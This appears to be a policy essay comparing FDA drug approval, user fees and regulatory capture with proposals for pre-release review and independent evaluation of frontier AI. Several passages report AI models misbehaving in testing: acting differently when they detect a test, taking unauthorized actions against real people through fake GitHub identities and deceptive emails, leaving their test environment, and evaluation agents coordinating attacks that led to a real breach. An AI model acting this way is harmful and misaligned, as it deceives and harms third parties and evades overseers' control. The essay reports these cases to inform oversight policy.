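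Critics object to the process as well as the standard. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. The consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills called for consistent standards that do not depend on "political, personal and scientific whims". The medical news site AJMC contrasted the policy with the agency's increased scrutiny of vaccines. In 2025 Prasad and Makary had called for new placebo-controlled trials of Covid-19 boosters for healthy people under 65.

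Rare diseases often have too few patients for even one conventional trial. In September 2025 the FDA told developers of drugs for very rare genetic diseases that one study with strong supporting evidence could be enough. In February 2026 it issued draft guidance on treatments designed for individual patients, which would rely more on evidence that a treatment corrects the known cause of a disease (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). Another plan for rare diseases followed in October. One analyst said the plan could leave investors with less of a "guessing game" (Jensen, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026).

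Companies may still have to guess how many trials the FDA will require, because its officials keep changing. Makary resigned in May 2026, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner. Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Bringing a drug to market usually takes more than seven years, so a company that plans on one trial today may apply for approval from officials who want two.

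## Whether approval before release would work for frontier AI

Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some AI executives have called for an "FDA for AI". The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes Senate testimony in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license the most capable systems and require them to pass specific tests before deployment. Most of these proposals left the comparison with drugs vague. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) identified the conditions drug approval relies on and asked whether frontier AI meets them. Carpenter is the political scientist who developed the models of FDA approval in the previous section.

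Approval regulation combines mandatory testing with the power to block a product's release based on the results. Rules for AI have often required only the testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but gave officials no power to block the release of a model that did badly.

The FDA can use both powers because six conditions hold. It can define the product, and it knows which firms make it. It has tests that measure the main risks, and it can see whether a firm has run them. It would probably notice a firm developing a drug in secret, and the industry is small and orderly enough to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that frontier AI might not yet meet these conditions, though they saw nothing that would prevent it from doing so later.

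### A product that keeps changing

Every tablet of a drug the FDA approves contains the same molecule, so the agency can use data from thousands of patients to learn something about how the next one will respond. A frontier model is much less stable. A customer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or connect it to software that lets it operate a computer. Either step can change what the model can do and how dangerous it is. The model that began recommending a hitman did so after researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code.

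A regulator that required a new approval for every change to a model would have thousands of applications to read, but if it never required one, most people would soon be using a version it hadn't approved. The rule has to specify which changes need a new approval, and that is hard without a good measure of risk.

The problem is smaller when a model stays on its developer's computers and customers use it over the internet, because the developer can monitor how they use it and withdraw it, as Merck withdrew Vioxx. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it whatever a regulator later decides. A regulator would have to approve such a model before publication, and assess what people could modify it to do as well as what it does as published.

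The firms are simpler to identify than the product, and there are few enough that a regulator could easily track them all. The largest investment in training a single model rose from about $600,000 in 2017 to more than $100 million by 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed approval scheme for AI. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), counts three American developers with a clear lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A few other American and Chinese companies follow.

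An agency that approved frontier models before release would struggle to keep track of the businesses that build services on them. These businesses make decisions that affect safety, such as which safeguards to add, but they usually know less about the model than its developer does and can't test it as thoroughly. In medicine, licensed doctors and pharmacists stand between the manufacturer and the patient, and courts can hold them responsible for their mistakes. AI has very little of this kind of licensing and liability so far.

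### Measuring harms that nobody has listed

Drug testers know roughly what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have developed standard measurements of liver damage and know how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of anything similar for catastrophic AI risks is perhaps the greatest obstacle to requiring approval. Experts can describe some of these risks but cannot put a probability on them, and there may be others that no one has yet imagined.

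Developers look for such dangers mainly by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators use to see whether an institution would survive a crisis. The stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 crash did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teams can likewise miss dangers they don't think to test for.

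A model is easier to test than a drug in one respect, because a developer can run far more trials. If testers send a model a million requests that are a fair sample of real use and see no harmful response, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harmful responses is below about 3 in a million. Few drugs get a trial that large. But a model that handles a billion requests a day could still produce up to about 3,000 harmful responses daily. A fair sample is also hard to get, because criminals search for the rare request that works and share it once they find it.

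The model may also behave differently during a test. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell cited research suggesting that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but differently in actual use. A drug cannot detect that it is in a trial, but if a model can detect that it is being tested, even a million clean results may reveal little about how it will behave after release. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, though in 2024 it was uncertain how much this could reveal about large models.

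More realistic tests can uncover things that nobody thought to list, but they also carry risks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave two models access to the internet, with some safeguards turned off, to test their hacking skills. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, these programmers had not agreed to take a risk. The institute's researchers do not fully understand why the models left the test environment.

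Even with good results, a regulator would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Under Montazerhodjat and Lo's rule for drugs, that depends on how much worse a wrong approval would be than a wrong refusal. Researchers can estimate this from national health data, but for frontier AI, one expert might say 10 times worse and another 10,000 times, and the second would demand evidence a thousand times stronger. Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone can always imagine a model ending the world, and if that alone justified refusal, no model would ever pass.

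### Danger before release

A frontier model can do damage before its developer releases it, because the company's own staff use it and thieves may copy its weights. Release is therefore rather late for a first inspection, whereas a drug that fails its trials harms nobody if it is never sold.

In August 2026 two OpenAI security researchers described how this had happened at their company. In early May, autonomous agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model struggled to complete security tasks within the normal limits, and they began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes became a kind of message board where the agents shared partial methods of attack and handed work to each other. The episode led to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during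 safety testing. In Meta's case, the testing contractor blamed a badly configured test environment that had given the model internet access.

A regulator would find it harder to see how an AI company tests a model than how a drug company runs a trial. Drug trials take place in clinics and hospitals, involve outside doctors and statisticians, and need the FDA's clearance before they start, so a company can hardly run one in secret. An AI company can test a model entirely on its own premises. If it runs ten tests and reports only the six with the best results, outsiders will not know about the other four unless someone inside tells them.

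Inspectors could reduce that problem, but they would need to be numerous and well informed. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Regulators also have less leverage over a company once they have allowed it to sell its product. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26.

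Frontier AI does better on how visible its development is. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips in large data centers and a great deal of electricity and money. The companies that supply the computing power could notice a training run even if the developer didn't disclose it. This is the strongest reply to the claim that AI is too easy to hide for approval to work, but it covers only large training runs, since fine-tuning an existing model or running a stolen copy takes far less computing power.

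A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model, also becomes less effective over time. *Certified Safe* reported that training computation was growing more than fourfold a year and that algorithms were improving at a similar pace. At that pace, a model that needed exactly the threshold amount would need only a sixteenth as much two years later. The regulator would then have to either lower the threshold, which would bring in more and smaller developers, or let capable models go unexamined.

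A developer could also move abroad. European countries long had weaker drug rules than the United States and eventually tightened them, which is somewhat reassuring. But weak rules abroad matter more for AI, because a dangerous model published in another country can reach Ohio over the internet the same day, whereas a drug sold only in France posed little risk to a patient there.

### Approval in stages

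*Certified Safe* tries to deal with early danger by requiring permission well before release. It models this on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of new aircraft types, which begins while the manufacturer is still designing the aircraft.

A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would first apply for a training authorization. The application would describe the model, give a timetable, and estimate how the model's abilities would progress, and the regulator would use it to verify security measures against theft. During training, the regulator would monitor the run and list the requirements for legal deployment, while the developer planned an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would receive a "deployment card" stating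 how the developer may deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

The estimates of ability are useful because the regulator can check them during training. If a half-trained model can already do things that the developer predicted only for the finished one, the regulator learns that the developer does not understand the training run and can intervene before it ends. With only a single examination at the end, the regulator would learn this too late.

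But inspecting models earlier still requires reliable tests. *Certified Safe* lists five major challenges, including writing a complete list of requirements and finding experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. An aircraft regulator can start from the load a wing must bear, but nobody has yet worked out the equivalent requirement for a model that might help make a biological weapon. Another challenge is that developers could deploy a model without permission, including inside the company, where outsiders are least likely to notice. The proposal therefore recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

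*Certified Safe* points to how few people had died on American airlines since 2010. That figure leaves out two crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people on the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Even in a mature field, a regulator can miss a fatal flaw when it relies heavily on what the manufacturer tells it.

### Whether the rule would create the missing knowledge

The AI Now Institute argues that much of the pharmaceutical industry was once as opaque as AI is today, and that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, governments should require approval before good tests exist, because developers have little reason to pay for such tests until their sales depend on them.

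The logic is sound within limits, since a firm that cannot sell its product without a test will pay for the test, and might even pay to invent one. The review of older drugs supports this reasoning, because nearly a third of them failed when the government finally asked for evidence that they worked.

However, a veto gives companies a reason to develop tests that satisfy the regulator, and those may not be tests that predict harm. Companies would prefer quick tests that their models can pass. The FDA could rely on blood counts in leukemia trials only because other evidence had linked them to survival. For AI, somebody outside the companies would have to check whether test results predict harm. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's standards grew alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics, and that the National Cancer Institute did much to shape the idea of testing in phases.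 Publicly funded science therefore contributed to those standards, along with the legal duty.

Drug regulators also had decades to learn, often from disasters such as the poisonous elixir of 1937. Carpenter and Ezell recognize that this way of learning does not suit the most severe AI risks, since the first failure might be hard to recover from.

AI Now doubts that FDA-style approval can be applied directly to frontier models. It argues that approval works best for particular applications, where a regulator can check whether a product does its job, as the FDA already does for medical devices that use AI. A general-purpose model has no single job, and testers may be unable to list its potential harms in advance. For these models, AI Now suggests learning from how financial regulators treat risks to the whole financial system, and it would at least require developers to document how they built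 a model and what data they used. Approving applications seems right for ordinary failures such as a wrong diagnosis, but it does less about a model that can break into computer systems before anyone has built an application with it.

### Executive Order 14409

American policy has moved somewhat closer to approval before release since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs security officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

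Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They also work with officials to choose those partners, which get early access to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

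The order gives the government no veto over releases. Section 3(c) rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, although some officials had compared the plan to an FDA for AI, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Tech Policy Press). A writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system in any case without a statute. But developers may be unable to avoid the testing, because nothing in the order lets a company opt out of the NSA's benchmarking (Breaking Defense, 2026).

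The restrictions that followed looked much less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available counterpart. The Center for American Progress reports that this removed both from public access, while the Brennan Center (2026) describes a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both accounts could be correct if Anthropic had no quick way to exclude only foreigners. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had planned an open launch of its new GPT-5.6, limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

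The Center for American Progress calls this effectively licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases. OpenAI changed its plans and waited 12 days in response to the request, which is fairly strong evidence that the government has a veto in practice. But this is only one case, and OpenAI might have agreed without the threat.

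In August the administration completed the voluntary framework the order had called for but declined to publish it, and it was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Unnamed sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and that it defines neither of those terms clearly. During the 30-day review, the model would sit in a high-security environment and the company's own employees would have limited access to it, which is an unusual attempt to deal with internal use. But officials asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so staff may already have used a model for months by then. The framework leaves out open models, including those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

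The arrangement has both parts of approval regulation, tests and a veto, but does not connect them. The order provides for tests but no veto, and the export controls, which acted as a veto, had no published link to test results. A drug company runs expensive trials because it knows roughly what evidence will get its product approved. An AI developer that does not know the standard has more reason to cultivate good relations with officials than to invest in safety.

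Some secrecy is justified, because developers who saw the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and the details might help hackers. Schools solve a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centers as independent assessors and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Neither change would require the government to reveal its tests.

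### Proposals that go further

Three well-known figures in AI have asked for more than the order provides. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for mandatory outside testing. Developers could then no longer decline testing, but a company whose model failed could still release it unless the law also made passing a condition of release.

In July Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, proposed a review before release. A review becomes a veto if the reviewer can forbid the release or prolong the review until the developer fixes the problem. A review without that power gives the government advance warning and the developer advice. This still has some value, because officials could use the time to protect hospitals and power grids from a model that is good at hacking.

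Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, called in October for a rule like the FDA's. Such a rule would let regulators veto a release and would put the burden of proof on the developer. A law on AI would also need to say whether a model can go on sale if officials miss their deadline, as drugs could before 1962, or has to wait for a decision. That choice matters at least as much as the length of the review. An understaffed agency would let dangerous models through if release were automatic after 30 days, and would hold back safe ones if there were no time limit.

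### Large firms and slower products

Approval could protect the biggest developers from competition. Grabowski and Vernon found that as drug regulation tightened, innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies, and AI Now, though sympathetic to the FDA, acknowledges that its hurdles reduce competition. If a review cost $10 million regardless of the model's size, it would add 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million one. A compute threshold could exempt start-ups, but the burden would then fall hardest on the second-tier companies that have the best chance of challenging the leaders.

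This is awkward for supporters of approval, because a concentrated industry helps make approval feasible. A regulator can watch five developers much more closely than fifty. A rule that drove out smaller developers would become harder to justify, even though it would be easier to enforce.

Keeping the rules secret makes matters worse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft framework before it was finished, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), while companies outside the meetings did not learn what it contained. Stan (2026) calls this an advantage for incumbents in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Developers of open models are exempt from the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Publishing the rules would remove much of the incumbents'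 advantage without weakening the review.

A government can also use the power to block products for political ends. The James Madison Institute, which favors voluntary testing by the Commerce Department, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The Center for American Progress shares this worry, and imagines a president delaying one company's model while approving that of a rival in which his family has invested. It proposes a law that would permit temporary restrictions but require the government to disclose them and let companies challenge them in court. Drug companies have such protections, which is partly why the FDA's much greater power seldom looks arbitrary.

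The other main objection is delay. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, called AI licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Delay also does more harm when the product protects people, and a model that finds software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers. The order's early access for trusted partners reduces this harm if officials choose the partners sensibly.

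The drug evidence suggests that the waiting period matters less than the evidence a regulator requires. Most of the years it takes to bring a drug to market are spent producing that evidence, and Peltzman's missing drugs were ones that companies never developed. A 30-day review of a frontier model is short by comparison. If it applied to every leading developer, none would lose ground to another, though developers outside the rule could still gain a month. The burden would be far greater if a regulator demanded proof against harms that no existing test can measure, because developers could not know how much research would satisfy it, or whether any would.

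## Who pays the regulator, and how fast it must decide

A regulator can decide faster without lowering its standard of proof by hiring more people to read the evidence. By the early 1990s the FDA had too few reviewers, and Congress was reluctant to pay for more. AIDS patients had protested for years about slow approvals, and drug companies were losing sales while their finished applications waited for review. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewers, and in return the agency commits to deciding most applications by a target date.

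The FDA can meet its target for deciding on a drug by rejecting it or asking for more data. If the agency misses the target, the drug still cannot go on sale, whereas before 1962 it could have. The agency first aimed to decide 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of applications for especially promising drugs within six. For new drugs, the targets are now ten and six months, counted from the end of a 60-day check that the application is complete.

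In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. A drug with annual sales of $500 million brings in that much in less than four days, so a company comes out well ahead if the fee buys even one extra month of sales. Companies nevertheless opposed fees at first, until Congress agreed that the money would add to the FDA's budget rather than replace part of it.

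The fees sped up reviews. The congressional auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to under 20 months in 2001. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, found that reviews took more than three years in 1983 and less than one year in 2017. But the fees did not speed up the production of evidence, and the whole path from the first authorized human trial to approval still took about eight years.

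The FDA now depends heavily on these fees. Darrow and colleagues report that they averaged $66 million a year from 1993 to 1997 and $820 million a year from 2013 to 2017. By 2018 they covered about 80 percent of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs. According to the agency's recent budget summaries, fees provide about two thirds of the funding for its whole human drugs program, which also includes inspections and safety monitoring.

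### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined whether the target dates had led the FDA to approve drugs too soon. They compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times, looking for safety problems that emerged once the drugs were in use.

After the law took effect, decisions bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Manufacturers were also more likely to discontinue at least one form of these drugs, such as a particular tablet strength.

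Safety withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn, the central estimate would imply a rate of about 10 percent for the deadline drugs, with an interval from under 3 percent to 36 percent.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that the link was not statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues answered that drugs approved just before a deadline still fared worse after corrections. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among these drugs. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

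Another possible explanation is that drugs that raise few doubts can win approval early, so the last weeks may contain more of the doubtful ones even if nobody rushes. The bunching shows that deadlines affected when the FDA decided, but it is weaker evidence that the FDA would have decided differently with another month.

Other research found that faster review did more good than harm. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the user fee laws was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper bound for the harm, based on drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, was about 56,000 years. *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no significant link between review speed and serious side effects after accounting for differences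 between drugs.

In the first of these studies, Philipson and colleagues used drug sales to estimate economic gains of $14 billion to $31 billion, then converted those gains into life-years at $100,000 each, rather than counting patients who lived longer. Like Peltzman's work on the 1962 amendments, this method assumes that what people buy is a good guide to what helps them. The estimate of harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with serious side effects.

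Even so, these results are compatible with the deadline study. Most drugs could have reached patients sooner at little risk, while a hurried last month of review led to mistakes on a few difficult ones. The auditor's figures are consistent with this explanation, since a little over 3 percent of new drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons in both the eight years before the law and the eight years after it. If so, the best response would be to keep the extra reviewers and make it easier to extend the deadline for a difficult drug.

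### Money, deadlines and capture

The deadline study doesn't show that industry money bought lenient approvals, a common criticism of the 1992 law, because both groups of drugs in its main comparison went through an agency that took fees. If the money alone had made reviewers lenient, they should have been lenient in every month of the review.

The source of the money doesn't seem to explain the faster reviews either. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that approval times fell as the FDA's staff grew, and that staff size mattered much more than whether fees or taxes paid for it. Congress could probably have bought much the same speed with public money and without fixed deadlines.

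It is harder to show that an industry has captured its regulator than to show that it pays the regulator fees or that the regulator decides quickly. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) ask for evidence that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry's own efforts caused the shift. Faster approval served the industry, but AIDS patients had also demanded it, and on balance it seems to have helped the public. An agency can also be captured without industry funding, for example if its staff hope to work for the companies later or rely on them for technical knowledge.

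The law does give companies a way to influence the FDA's priorities. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with industry representatives. The FDA can't easily abandon these negotiations, because it would lose most of the money for its reviewers if Congress let the fees lapse. For the first ten years, the fees could pay for reviewing new drugs but not for monitoring them after approval. This distorted the agency's abilities, since it got much better at deciding quickly without improving as much at catching mistakes.

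Drug companies pay the FDA a fee fixed under the law, but a company that dislikes the agency's decision still can't take its money to a more agreeable one. Bond issuers can do roughly that with credit-rating agencies. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings of the same bonds from the period when Standard & Poor's still charged investors but Moody's already charged issuers. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After it too began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

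### A self-regulator for frontier AI

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body to review models before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Developers would join the AI body voluntarily at first. Once the process was shown to work, they would have to take part in order to release a model in the United States.

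According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. There is no public sign that the plan had produced a working body by early December. In the September White House accord, developers instead pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and so far they have picked their own.

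The voluntary stage would be the weakest part of the plan. Brokers must belong to FINRA to do business with the public, so they cannot escape a harsh examination by resigning. An AI developer could leave a voluntary body and stop funding it, and the body's staff would know this while writing their first reports. Those same reports would be used to judge whether the process had worked.

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, three specialists, two of whom advised federal agencies on AI, accept the FINRA model as reasonable but worry about who would control it. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, but public members can also have conflicts of interest. As those conflicts change, a board's attention can drift from the public's priorities. The specialists compare developers that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that pay for their own ratings, a practice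 that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

Even an honest evaluator needs access to the models. Developers currently grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements. Most of the people who can test frontier models well work for private companies, so a public body would have trouble hiring them. Such a body would also attract spies, because it would hold unreleased models from every leading developer.

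A shortage of testers makes a short deadline riskier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A regulator would need six or seven people to do the same work in 30 days, assuming they could divide it neatly. Their work would answer only one question about one company, and two developers might well release models in the same month.

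This body would struggle with measurement as much as an FDA for AI would, and more staff would not solve the problem. Models reach the top scores on existing benchmarks, and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans to audit AI companies are premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This also makes capture harder to detect, because when experts can reasonably disagree about a result, outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator judged it honestly or did the company a favor.

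A Council on Foreign Relations paper proposes keeping three jobs separate in organization and funding. One group would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an existing engineering body. Evaluation would be the third job, and every evaluator could use the shared tools.

This would stop a company from paying the people who write its standards, but the industry would still have some influence, because whoever builds the tools strongly affects what is easy to measure. If the tools tested for hacking skills but not deception, evaluators would probably do the same. The people who write the standards should therefore be able to decide which tools the industry pays for.

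### Pooling the money

Companies have paid jointly for inspectors before. After a boiler explosion killed a worker at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers. It grew into the TÜV organizations, which now inspect cars and many other products. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI developers, who would pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors.

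Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest. The fund would set qualifications for assessors, rotate them so none grew too close to one company, and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company and overlooked signs of fraud.

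A field experiment in India gives good reason to expect this would help. Factories in Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose some factories for a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The researchers assigned auditors to these factories, a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Auditors became 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

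The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show the effect of pooled payment alone. The repeated measurements may have mattered a lot, because an auditor who lied about smoke risked getting caught. Nobody can yet check an AI safety assessment that simply. A pooled fund could still pay a second team to repeat an assessment without seeing the first team's answer, which would at least reveal large disagreements.

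*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Its proposals would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modeled on the board that Congress created after Enron to oversee accounting firms.

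Planned spending exceeds the 2025 proposal. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, four times the top contribution Koivula and Tlaie proposed. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better.

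An evaluator can also find money elsewhere, as METR has. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study of research speed, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't give METR any right to see or publish Anthropic's data.

### Evaluators inside the companies

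Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, can follow a model through training and internal use, and need not rush to finish before launch. METR assessed several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and intends to repeat the exercise periodically rather than before each release.

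In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms for three of these arrangements differ considerably.

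| Evaluator and company | Team or duration | What the company can restrict | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Can require redactions in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture; no veto over publication | Its own assessments, and whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Can request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Two reports, and how redactions limited them |
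| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can request redaction of non-public information | Results for released models only, and which requests OpenAI refused |

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff do not have comparable access. They can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish the results. The public will therefore learn least about models in internal use, where some of the most serious dangers may first appear.

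Apollo needs OpenAI's approval before holding substantive conversations with employees who are not on an agreed list. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Evaluators who rely on approved documents and employees may never hear about a problem they didn't know to ask about.

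OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. The pilots improve on testing a finished model from outside. But researchers at Nightingale think the limits could leave Apollo without a definite finding, according to EconoTimes's *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

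Anthropic's terms look more generous, but its first major test was discouraging. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That right was much broader than the terms announced in October, which allowed redactions only in narrow categories. Work on the assessment had begun in August, however, so it may have come under different terms.

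METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it was unable to discuss. This is valuable because readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

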